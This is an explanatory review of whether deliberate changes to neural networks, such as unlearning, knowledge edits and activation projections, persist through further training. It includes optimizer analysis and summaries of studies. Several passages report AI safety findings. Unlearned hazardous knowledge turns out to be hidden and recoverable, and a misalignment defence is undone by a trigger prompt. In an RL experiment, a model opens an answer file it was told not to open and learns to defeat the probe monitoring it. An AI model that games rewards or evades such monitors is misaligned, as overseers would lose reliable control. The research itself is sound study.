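# Do changes made to a neural network during training survive further training?

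## What counts as an edit, and what it means for one to last

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the function does its job well. Researchers sometimes change the network directly during training, by deleting an unwanted feature, suppressing a body of knowledge, or adding a new fact. Training then continues on the changed network. The question of whether the change survives has come up in different forms in continual learning, interpretability, machine unlearning, knowledge editing and data poisoning.

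*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. The researchers took DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large set of photographs, and trained it further to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In their 2,066 training pictures, every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water, so the network could classify them all by background alone. After ordinary training, it scored 51.6% on the group of test pictures it handled worst. To find the shortcut inside the network, the researchers showed it 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds, and averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions. One of the edits they tried deletes the part of the activity that lies along that average difference, and training then resumes on the same pictures. With this edit at an intermediate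 layer, the original detector for the background fell to chance, but a more flexible detector could still read the background there.

Whether the removal worked depends on what one means by removal, and on how one checks.

### How training changes a network

The adjustable settings are called *weights*, and a large language model has billions of them. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network is doing on its training examples. A *gradient step* works out, for each weight, which way to nudge it so that the loss falls, and then nudges all of them at once. In its simplest form, with $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, the rule is

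$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Common optimizers, such as Adam, also keep running averages for each weight (the *optimizer state*). Editing only the weights leaves these averages unchanged. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at some step, from which training can resume.

A neural network computes in layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. A feature such as "water in the background" often corresponds to a *direction*, a vector along which the layer's activations shift when the feature is present. A *projection* removes the part of the activations that lies along chosen directions.

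The rule above doesn't specify how the network should solve its task. As Fel and colleagues put it, two features that reduce the loss equally well are equally good choices under the training objective. Gradient steps taken after an edit also depend only on the loss, so nothing in them is designed to preserve or reverse the change.

Language models are trained in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. *Mid-training* continues in much the same way on a smaller, more selective mixture. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant through example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Customers, or anyone who has downloaded the weights, may then *fine-tune* the model, which means training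 it further on a modest amount of their own data.

### Kinds of edit

An *edit* is a deliberate change to a model's weights, activations or training signal, made before training has ended. Training includes any later fine-tuning, even by someone else. If a company suppresses a model's knowledge of some subject and releases the weights, and a stranger fine-tunes them a year later, the suppression counts as an edit.

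A *one-off edit* is made once, and nothing holds it in place afterwards. For example, a researcher might zero a set of weights, save the checkpoint and resume training. A *standing constraint* is an edit enforced at every later training step, such as a projection that stays in the network. It preserves only the specific change it enforces. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and colleagues work, has argued that if the training data imply a concept, blocking one predetermined direction for it will eventually fail, because the model will learn another way to express it.

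Edits also differ in whether they remove something or add something, which affects what it means for them to last. A removal fails if the old function comes back, whereas an addition fails if the new one fades, which can happen even when no later example contradicts it. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that facts researchers had written into a model survived fine-tuning less well than facts the model had learned in pretraining. The suggested reason is that pretraining presents a fact in many different wordings, whereas an editing method typically changes a few layers or relies on a single phrasing. Measurements in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) fit this explanation. The edits shifted activations slightly and locally, and fine-tuning shifted them broadly enough to overwrite the difference.

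### What can happen to a removed function

Suppose the edit removes something, and the unwanted behaviour stops. Training resumes. There are four possibilities.

- The change stays, and the function remains absent however long training goes on.
- The function returns in the weights that carried it before.
- The function returns elsewhere, in other weights, another layer or another direction, while the place that the researchers edited still looks clean.
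- The function never left. The edit stopped it from showing in the output, and the machinery behind it stayed in the network throughout.

A *rebuild* is the return of a removed function through later updates, whether in the old weights or in new ones. A hidden function needs no rebuilding because it is still in the network. Its behaviour returns when later updates disturb whatever was covering it, which may take very little. The two cases are very easy to confuse because both records show the behaviour present before the edit, absent just after it, and present again some thousand steps later.

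When a model regains lost knowledge after further training, that cannot settle whether the knowledge had been hidden or had been erased and learned again. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that fine-tuning changes the weights and so in effect produces a new model, whose abilities are uncertain evidence about the old one. The researchers therefore changed only the prompt, so any knowledge they recovered was already in the model. By stressing the words most closely tied to the missing knowledge, they recovered about twice as much of it as repeated random sampling of answers did. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) similarly reports that models that had passed standard tests of forgetting gave different results when researchers reworded the questions and chose their prompts strategically. The problem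 also extends to behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model with a defence against broad misbehaviour again met the threshold for it under a trigger prompt, although the researchers tried this at only one setting.

Hiding may even be the usual result in some areas. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that various teams had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide it. Some of these models picked the right letter on multiple-choice questions barely more often than chance. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of 23 models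 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before.

*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an ICLR Blogposts essay, gives a general reason to expect this, though it offers no measurements. According to the essay, a network stores the same knowledge across many layers and modules rather than in a single place, so one update rarely makes it inaccessible by every route. The tests above can prove that knowledge remained but not that it was erased, because a failed prompt may just be the wrong prompt.

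### Three kinds of later training

"Further training" can mean at least three things. The run may resume on *more of the same data*, as with the birds, so whatever originally made the feature useful still does. In *benign fine-tuning*, the later data serves some other purpose and isn't meant to undo the edit. Or someone may choose examples to reverse the edit, as researchers do in a *relearning test* to see how quickly a removed function returns.

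An edit that survives one kind of further training can fail another, because each sends different gradients through the weights. Results can differ greatly even within benign fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and trained it to forget ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets. The first asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. When the model had been trained to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted material, the first set brought back none of the forgotten names, even after many steps. The second brought them back within a few steps, so a test using only the first set would have made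 the edit look robust.

The length of further training also matters. Resumed pretraining is typically longer than a relearning test and, unlike the test, isn't directed at the edit. Fel and colleagues warn that an intervention that looks harmless over a short run may fail over a longer one, so surviving a brief attack is weak evidence that an edit would survive a month of ordinary training.

### How researchers measure persistence

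The most direct measure is behaviour: whether the model still does the thing. It is indispensable, and, as the hidden cases show, insufficient.

A second way to check an edit is to look inside the network with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a feature from activations. A probe is fitted to the network it was trained on, so if later updates move the feature to a new direction, the old probe no longer detects it, although the feature is still there. A *refitted probe*, trained again on the changed model, can find it. Fel and colleagues arrange the options in five levels: reuse the old probe, refit a linear one, refit a nonlinear one at the same layer, look in another layer, or give the inputs and outputs to a separate model. In one of their experiments, a 9-billion-parameter language model solved number puzzles under reinforcement learning, with the answer in a file it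 had instructions not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates. A penalty on the internal signal for opening it stopped the behaviour. But when gradients could flow through the probe itself, the old probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, close to guessing, while a refitted linear probe still scored 0.97 to 0.98, which shows that the network still represented the feature.

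Another measure is speed, the number of steps or tokens of text it takes for the function to return. Speed is hard to compare fairly. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, uses relearning to check whether obscured information is still in the weights, and its results suggested that text closer to the forgotten subject restores more of it. Yoon and colleagues reran the comparison and found that the datasets differed in size, so one pass through each gave some models more gradient steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during retraining. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared.

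A recovery time means little on its own, because a network can also learn something from scratch. It should be compared with the time taken by a model that never learned the material. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made image classifiers forget one class of pictures, and also trained ten networks from scratch without that class. They then fine-tuned both groups on five pictures from the class and counted the passes through the data (*epochs*) until accuracy on it reached 90%.

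| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs to recovery | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

Most of the never-trained networks also learned the class, so recovery alone doesn't show that an unlearned network had retained anything. The stronger evidence is that SSD and POUR-D recovered it faster than the never-trained networks did. SCRUB was the fastest, but its time is the least informative because it scored 0% on the other classes, as would a network that labelled every picture with the relearned class. The comparison with never-trained networks also varies between datasets. In *UNO* (2025), which applies unlearning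 to image generators, every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits resisted relearning better than the never-trained reference, while every one trained on faces resisted it worse.

The phrase "never learned it" is also ambiguous. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates removing the effect of particular examples from removing the whole concept behind them. If the examples to forget are two pictures of circles, and the training data contain many more circles, a network retrained without those two will still recognise circles. That network is the right reference for someone who wants their own pictures out of the data. Someone who wants the concept gone needs a reference network that has never seen a circle. Even a well-chosen reference can be impossible to match consistently. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence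 in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that, for a simple linear model, two copies that learned the same data in different orders diverge exponentially fast under gradient ascent, so after enough steps they cannot both match one retrained model. For large language models, retraining from scratch is usually too expensive to try.

A cheaper comparison isolates the edit itself. A *matched control branch* is a copy of the same checkpoint, trained on the same later data without the edit. If $m$ is the quantity of interest, the effect still present after $h$ further steps is

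$$D(h) = m_{\text{edited}}(h) - m_{\text{control}}(h).$$

Without the control, a feature that was fading anyway would count as a successful removal. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) tested a small intervention, tripling weight decay (the steady pull of all weights towards zero) for 200 steps. Both branches started with the same optimizer state and random seed and saw the same batches in the same order. Truong ran each comparison three times from each of 114 checkpoints, with a different batch order each time, to separate the variation in $D(h)$ due to the checkpoint from that due to chance differences between continuations. The checkpoint's share was 0.93 at 500 steps, 0.59 at 1,000 and 0.53 at 2,000. These figures come from a one-layer network learning modular arithmetic and will not carry over to a language model,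 but there too a single pair of runs probably becomes less informative the longer one waits to see whether an edit has lasted.

These measures have to show why some edits last and others do not. The cause could be the edit itself, including how much of the network it changed and whether anything continues to enforce it. It could be the optimizer, whose running averages still reflect gradients from before the edit. Or it could be mainly the later data, and whether the removed function would still lower the loss. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the later data matter most, the network should eventually relearn a useful function but not a useless one, however carefully or crudely either was removed. If the form of the edit matters most, two methods that remove the same function should have different results after the same further training.

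## How the optimizer responds to weights that have been changed

Plain gradient descent stores no information about earlier steps, so its response to an edit depends only on the loss around the new weights. Adam's response also depends on its optimizer state from before the edit. This section covers plain gradient descent first because it has an exact solution.

### Which displacements training reverses

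Near a minimum, a smooth loss is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. The *curvature* $\lambda$ measures the steepness. Moving the weights a distance $\delta$ from the minimum along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$. The slope there is $\lambda\delta$, so a gradient step with step size $\eta$ gives

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\lambda\,\delta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_h = (1-\eta\lambda)^h\,\delta_0.$$

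Under gradient descent, the edits that last are those that barely change the loss. Suppose an edit moves the weights one unit along each of two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.001, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$. The first displacement raises the loss by 0.5 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, so half of it is gone in seven steps and about $10^{-46}$ of it remains after 1,000. The second raises the loss by 0.0005 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so about 90% of it remains after 1,000 steps, and halving it takes about 6,900.

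The same factor applies to the difference between an edited run and its matched control branch. Subtracting one run's update from the other's cancels the position of the minimum, so the result holds even if later data move the minimum, as long as the curvature is the same for both runs.

Further training can restore a network's function while leaving its weights changed. For example, suppose a network outputs $w_1 + w_2$ and is trained toward a target of 1 with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-1)^2$. The weights start at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, and a researcher sets $w_1$ to 0. Both weights then receive the same gradient and rise to 0.5. This restores the output to 1, but half of it now comes from $w_2$, which contributed nothing before. The edit had lowered both weights by 0.5 and shifted another 0.5 from $w_1$ to $w_2$. Training reversed the first part, because the loss has curvature 2 for changes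 that move both weights together. It kept the second because the curvature is 0 for changes that trade one weight against the other.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many pairs of matrices that can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing any prediction. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, multiplied one matrix of a pair by a constant and divided the other by the same constant. In a 24-layer model with 123.8 million weights, the constant grew with depth to about 100, so the size ratio between query and key matrices in the deepest layer reached about 10,000 to 1. After 5,000 further training steps with a fresh optimizer, the ratio was still about 460 to 1, or two-thirds of the original imbalance on a logarithmic scale. The edit also harmed the model's performance, with a final perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per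 token, so lower is better) of 24.62, against 20.84 for the control.

The bowl picture fails in several ways:

- If $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the displacement, which then grows. It also grows where the curvature is negative, as on a ridge.
- A large edit can carry the weights out of the bowl altogether, and training may then settle in a different minimum.
- Curvature changes along the way. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, checked this for single updates while language models learned a second task. In one sample, the initial slope accounted for most of the damage in 17 of 19 large increases in the loss on the first task. But in a separate experiment one step had a slope that predicted a fall of 0.13 and produced a rise of 0.29.

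Deleting a whole feature usually moves a network much further than one update does, so the local picture is less trustworthy there.

### What Adam stores, and for how long

*Momentum* replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with a running average, the first moment:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,m_t.$$

Adam keeps this average and adds a second moment, a running average of the squared gradient. It divides each weight's step by the square root of that average:

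$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because both averages start at zero, they are too small at first, so Adam uses the step number $t$ to correct them to $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. Late in training these corrections have almost no effect. The common variant AdamW also subtracts $\eta\omega\theta_t$ at each step, where $\omega$ is the strength of the weight decay.

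The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. If every gradient after an edit were zero, the leftover momentum would still move the weights by

$$\beta_1 + \beta_1^2 + \beta_1^3 + \dots = \frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} = 9$$

further steps of the last size. It halves about every 7 steps, because $0.9^{6.6} \approx 0.5$. The second moment takes about 690 steps to halve.

In reinforcement learning, the gradient is sometimes zero for many steps in a row. *ANCORA* (2026) analyses training in which a model earns a reward only for a correct solution, and about 97% of its groups of attempts produce no gradient. It estimates that momentum keeps moving the weights for about ten zero-gradient steps.

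Adam's second moment also affects which edits last. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, so the gradient's scale has almost no effect on the step size. A weight with tiny gradients that all point the same way moves about as fast as one with huge gradients, so the example in which 90% of an edit remains after 1,000 steps doesn't apply directly to Adam. Under Adam, an edit along a shallow direction lasts mainly when the gradient that would undo it is small compared with the noise from one batch to the next.

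### Frozen weights that still move

Some edits try to hold weights fixed by masking their gradients, which means setting the gradients to zero. This works under plain gradient descent without weight decay. Under Adam, leftover momentum still moves the weights by the equivalent of nine steps, and weight decay keeps shrinking them throughout training. With a learning rate of $\eta = 3\times10^{-4}$ and weight decay of $\omega = 0.1$, AdamW shrinks a weight whose gradient is masked to 5% of its original value over 100,000 steps.

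An older way of applying weight decay, which adds $\omega\theta$ to the gradient before Adam processes it, is worse at preserving changes. *Spec2Weights* (2026) points out that if a weight never receives any gradient from the data, only the decay term remains. Adam then rescales that term to a step of about $\eta$, however small the weight is. At $\eta = 10^{-4}$, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 200 steps.

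The same analysis applies to *dead units*, which output zero on every training input and so receive no gradient. Decay that shrinks a unit's input weights and bias by the same factor leaves it dead. But with momentum, strong enough decay can make the weights change sign, and the unit can then become active without any gradient from the data. At a momentum of 0.9, this requires $\eta\omega$ above 0.0026, which is far above common settings.

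AdamW's weight decay has damaged a large model by changing weights that were meant to stay fixed. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added 32,000 word pieces for Indian languages to a 30-billion-parameter model. They meant to train only the new vocabulary entries, so they zeroed the gradients of everything else. Over 8,000 steps, weight decay still moved the old entries by about 4%. Just after the vocabulary was enlarged, the model scored 71.5% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Its score then fell to 34.0%, not far above guessing. The team fixed the problem by copying the old entries before every optimizer step and restoring them right after it.

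*ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) uses an AdamW setup that freezes a weight on any step where its gradient is missing. The optimizer skips the whole update, including decay, and doesn't advance the weight's step counter. A gradient of zero doesn't trigger this skip, so the weight can still change. Such unintended changes also matter for gradient routing, for which researchers have altered the Adam rule itself.

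### Overshoot after a sudden jump in gradients

An edit can make some gradients much larger overnight, for instance by breaking something that the rest of the network relied on. Adam then divides the new gradients by an average that still reflects the old, small ones. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out the consequence for a gradient that has long been constant and suddenly grows by a factor $k$. On the $n$-th step after the jump, the update, in units of the learning rate, is

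$$u_n = \frac{\beta_1^{n} + k(1-\beta_1^{n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{n} + k^2(1-\beta_2^{n})}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1-\beta_1^{n}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{n}}} \quad\text{for large } k.$$

The first step is $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2} = 0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate. The first moment adjusts to the new gradients faster than the second does, so the step size rises to a peak of about 6.6 times the learning rate on the twelfth step and is still above 3 times on the hundredth. If the enlarged gradients point towards undoing the edit, Adam undoes it several times faster than usual during these steps.

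The size of the overshoot depends strongly on $\beta_2$. Language-model runs often set it to 0.95, as Kim and *ExpertMuon-Compass* do. At that value, the second moment halves in about 14 steps, and the step size after a jump starts at 0.45 times the learning rate and peaks at about 1.1 times. An overshoot measured at one setting is therefore a poor guide to a run at the other.

Adam also takes an unusually large first step on weights that are deleted and later reactivated. In *dynamic sparse training*, most of a network's weights are absent at any time, and the algorithm periodically deletes some active weights and activates others. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 240-million-parameter language model with a quarter of its weights active. The loss jumped after each exchange. A newly activated weight's running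 averages start at zero, but Adam's step counter is already high, so Adam no longer corrects for the zero start and the first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate. Deleting weights without activating new ones caused no spikes, and keeping the optimizer state for reactivated weights removed most or all of the jump.

That state isn't normally available, so Xiao and colleagues gave each reactivated weight its own step counter, starting from zero. This turns the correction back on and reduces the first step to about one learning rate. They also raised the learning rate of those weights gradually from zero. Anyone who resets whole units partway through training also has to choose whether to give the reset weights their own step counters.

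### Resetting the optimizer

If an edit leaves the optimizer's stored averages out of date, deleting them seems the obvious remedy. Early evidence came from reinforcement learning on Atari games, where an agent fits its predictions to targets produced by an older copy of itself, and a new copy replaces the old one every few thousand updates. Each replacement changes the loss rather than the weights, but it makes the averages out of date just as an edit does. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach, 2023) measured the cosine between momentum and the current gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.389 just before a replacement and −0.002 just after.

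Resetting both moments at each replacement improved the scores. Resetting only the second moment helped considerably, but resetting only the first had little effect, even though the old first moment pointed in an irrelevant direction. The moments' half-lives may explain the difference. With up to 8,000 updates between replacements, an outdated first moment fades almost at once, while an outdated second moment distorts updates for a sizeable part of the interval.

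Ellis and colleagues, by contrast, found that a full reset did worse than ordinary Adam. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and tested another agent on ten Atari games. Relative to human players, the agent scored 28.8% with ordinary Adam, 23.5% with a full reset, and 65.7% when they kept both moments and reset only the step counter. On the games that Asadi and colleagues had used, a full reset again did worse than ordinary Adam, although it roughly matched the scores in the earlier paper, so the earlier gain may be partly due to a weaker baseline. Another drawback of a full reset is that the first step afterwards moves every weight by about the full learning rate, in a direction set by one noisy batch.

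Takahashi (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, found more direct evidence of the second moment's influence by training small networks to compress two signals into two numbers, so that the signals competed for space. Two training routes produced networks with nearly the same preference for one signal. Ten updates favouring the other signal then reversed that preference in 67.5% of the networks from one route and in none from the other. Swapping the second moments between the routes reversed which route adapted more, while swapping the first moments changed little. The difference between the routes was greatest after 10 to 20 updates and had disappeared by 500.

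Kim ran the closest test of an actual edit to a language model. Kim trained a 31-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps, applied the scale-trading edit described above, and continued training for 2,500 steps with different treatments of the optimizer state. Each edited run had a matched control with the same treatment, and the figures are averages over seven random seeds.

| Optimizer state after the edit | Perplexity above the matched control |
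|---|---|
| Reset | 0.277 ± 0.015 |
| Kept unchanged, so out of date (stale) | 0.056 ± 0.015 |
| Kept, but stale only in the deeper half of the layers | 0.056 ± 0.007 |
| Kept and rescaled to fit the edited weights | 0.054 ± 0.015 |

Runs with stale and correctly rescaled optimizer states differ by only 0.002, so nearly all of the penalty in those runs comes from where the edit left the weights, not from the mismatch with the optimizer. This makes sense if the 31-million-parameter runs used Kim's default $\beta_2$ of 0.95. The edit threw off the second moment in the deepest layer by a factor of about 80, and at that $\beta_2$ the error would fade within roughly 90 steps.

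The larger penalty after a reset is harder to interpret because the reset runs also started a new learning-rate schedule, while the others continued the old one. Kim warns against attributing the gap to the reset moments alone. The difference in schedules can make a harmful edit look helpful. The unedited model reached a perplexity of 23.92 with its optimizer state and schedule kept, while the edited one reached a lower perplexity of 23.54 with both restarted.

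### How much of the undoing comes from momentum

When further training undoes an edit, nearly all of the reversal comes from gradients computed after the edit, rather than from momentum left over from before it. Many of these gradients act a few steps late, through momentum, because at $\beta_1 = 0.9$ the newest gradient has a weight of only 10% in each step's average.

Ruscio and colleagues measured this split for a learned behaviour rather than a deliberate edit. They taught three small language models to classify the sentiment of sentences, then trained them on news topics with the optimizer state carried over. Each Adam update went into two parts, one from the current gradient and one from stored history, and the researchers calculated how each part affected the old task. They looked in particular at *leakage*, the loss of probability from the old answers to other words. In one run with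 the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, leakage raised the old-task loss by 4.5 nats over 128 updates, which corresponds to a typical probability falling about 90-fold. The estimated contributions were:

| Source of the movement | Contribution to leakage (nats) |
|---|---|
| Momentum inherited from the old task | +0.017 |
| New-task gradients 17 or more updates old | +1.841 |
| New-task gradients 5 to 16 updates old | +3.382 |
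| New-task gradients 1 to 4 updates old | −0.649 |
| Current gradient | −0.675 |

The inherited momentum accounts for less than half a percent of history's total. In all 13 runs that the researchers analysed this way, history as a whole increased leakage and the current gradient reduced it. So momentum can damage an earlier change, mainly by carrying forward gradients from the new training. Clearing it once, at the moment of the edit, would prevent almost none of that damage.

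Clearing momentum later in training can lower the old-task loss. One experiment reset momentum at updates 8, 32 and 64, kept the size of the next step the same, and trained for 32 more updates. Averaged over these restart points, the old-task loss ended lower with the reset in all six Adam runs, by an average of 0.127 nats for Pythia. The advantage nearly vanished when compared at equal new-task loss, with differences of +0.004 and −0.026 at two loss levels, so much of the benefit seems to have come with less learning of the new task.

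Momentum is harmless after an edit because it refreshes quickly, but it can destabilise training when it can't refresh. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that, in a 60-million-parameter model, randomly skipping updates to the second moment gradually worsened the final loss, while skipping updates to the first moment (momentum) destabilised training far more.

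Over longer runs, the weights themselves matter more than the optimizer's moments. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a test on small networks learning modular arithmetic. The researchers combined the overall size of one parent network's weights with the direction of another's, then resumed training with either fresh moments or those of one of the parents. A score for which parent's solution emerged was typically between 0.5 and 0.7 in absolute value, and changing the moments shifted it by at most 0.08.

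*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) studies traits that pass between models through data that doesn't openly show them. The researchers transplanted weights and the optimizer's moments, which carry gradient history, between runs while holding the data order and random numbers fixed. In TinyLlama, a small language model, the direction of the later response followed the transplanted gradient history, but the pattern across individual prompts did not carry over. A developer who removes a trait from the weights and resumes training with the old optimizer state may therefore bring back a trace of it, even if ordinary momentum fades within a few dozen steps.

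## Removing a direction that carries an unwanted feature

A projection changes activations, rather than weights like the edits in the last section. If the projection stays in the network during further training, gradient steps can't disable it, but they can change the weights so that the network represents the feature along a different direction.

### Whether the feature had gone in the first place

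To find a direction to delete, researchers often train a linear probe for the feature and take the direction that the probe uses. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether deleting that direction removes the feature. The test networks tracked a property of a sequence as they processed it, such as whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (*parity*), or how many brackets were open. After the deletion, a new probe recovered the feature even though the networks had no further training. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 for one network that counted brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for one that tracked parity. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

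A two-number example from Jiang shows how a feature can survive the removal of the direction a probe uses to read it. Suppose a layer stores a feature $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the new probe is fitted only after further training, the result looks exactly as if training had rebuilt the feature. Fitting a new probe right after the edit, before any further training, distinguishes the two cases and requires only one extra probe.

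*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for a deletion that defeats every linear probe. Suppose the feature sorts examples into classes, such as land and water backgrounds. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the class:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{class } i] = \mathbb{E}[h] \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov}(h, \text{class}) = 0.$$

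A projection therefore has to remove the *covariance direction*, along which the activations shift on average when the feature changes. A probe's direction is usually different, because the probe also avoids directions that vary for unrelated reasons. In the two-number example the covariance direction is $(1, 1)$, and projecting it out leaves $(0, 0)$. In a small network, Fel and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.27 to 0.52 between the two directions. Projecting out the probe's direction left the feature perfectly readable to a new linear probe and didn't change the network's accuracy.

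The eraser in *LEACE* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the directions that covary with the unwanted feature, and reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that prevent linear probes from detecting the feature, this one changes the activations least. Nonlinear probes may still detect it.

Jiang repeatedly deleted a probe's direction and fitted a new probe, stopping when new probes did no better than chance or 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions had been deleted. On parity and a task about composing permutations, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which suggested that the networks hardly needed the feature. Deleting the whole set reversed that conclusion, removing between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. Deleting random sets of the same size removed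 at most 3.9%.

### Why a rebuild starts at the first step

Suppose the projection did remove everything a linear probe could find. Fel and colleagues work out what happens next in the simplest network that allows a rebuild. The input $x$ contains some wanted features $x_c$ and one unwanted feature $x_u$, all with mean zero and variance one. A first layer computes activations $z = Wx$. The projection $P = I - AA^\top$ deletes the directions in the columns of $A$, which carry $x_u$, and a final layer $w$ adds up the rest:

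$$\hat y = w^\top P\, W x.$$

The network is already well trained when the projection goes in. Write $\delta$ for the error signal on one example, which for squared loss is $\hat y - y$. By the chain rule, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta\,(Pw)\,x^\top$. Averaging over examples and moving downhill gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}(\delta x)^\top, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -PW\,\mathbb{E}(\delta x),$$

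where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The column $W_u$ determines how the unwanted feature enters the activations, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dW_u}{dt} = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}(\delta x_u).$$

Both factors are large immediately after the edit. Before it, the error of a well-trained network is uncorrelated with every input, so $\mathbb{E}(\delta x_u)$ is zero. The projection then removes the term $\beta_u x_u$ from the prediction, where $\beta_u$ is the network's weight on the unwanted feature. If $x_u$ is independent of the wanted features, $\mathbb{E}(\delta x_u)$ becomes $-\beta_u$. The other factor, $Pw$, is the part of the final layer that the projection does not change, and it must be large because the wanted features reach the output through it.

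Neither factor depends on how much of the new encoding already exists, so even after an exact deletion, the first gradient step of size $\eta$ restores $\eta\lVert Pw\rVert^2\beta_u$ of the lost weight on the feature. If the growth rate were proportional to the new encoding, an exact deletion would prevent regrowth. A more exact deletion makes the rebuild start from a lower point but barely changes its speed.

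Every column of $W$ moves along the same vector $Pw$, so the unwanted feature reappears on the direction that the final layer already uses for the wanted features. The old encoding does not change, because $A^\top P = 0$ and so no gradient has a component along the deleted directions.

In a small example, a network has two hidden units with values $x_c$ and $x_u$, and it adds them to produce the target $y = x_c + x_u$. Projecting out the second unit makes $Pw = (1, 0)$ and leaves an output of $x_c$. The error is then $\delta = -x_u$, so $\mathbb{E}(\delta x_u) = -1$. With a step size of 0.1, one training step changes the first unit's value to $x_c + 0.1\,x_u$, and training continues until this unit alone supplies $x_c + x_u$. The second unit still equals $x_u$ and keeps its output weight of 1, but the projection stops it from affecting the output.

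Fel and colleagues note that a weight cut off by the projection keeps its initial value. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from their equations. If someone later lifts the projection, the old encoding contributes again, on top of the rebuilt one. In the example, the output becomes $x_c + 2x_u$, so the network relies on the unwanted feature twice as heavily as it did before the projection was added. More generally, if training has rebuilt a weight of $\hat\beta_u(t)$ on the feature, the total weight becomes $\beta_u + \hat\beta_u(t)$. Lifting the projection before any further training restores the original network, but lifting it after a complete rebuild raises the loss by $\tfrac12\beta_u^2$, as much as adding it did.

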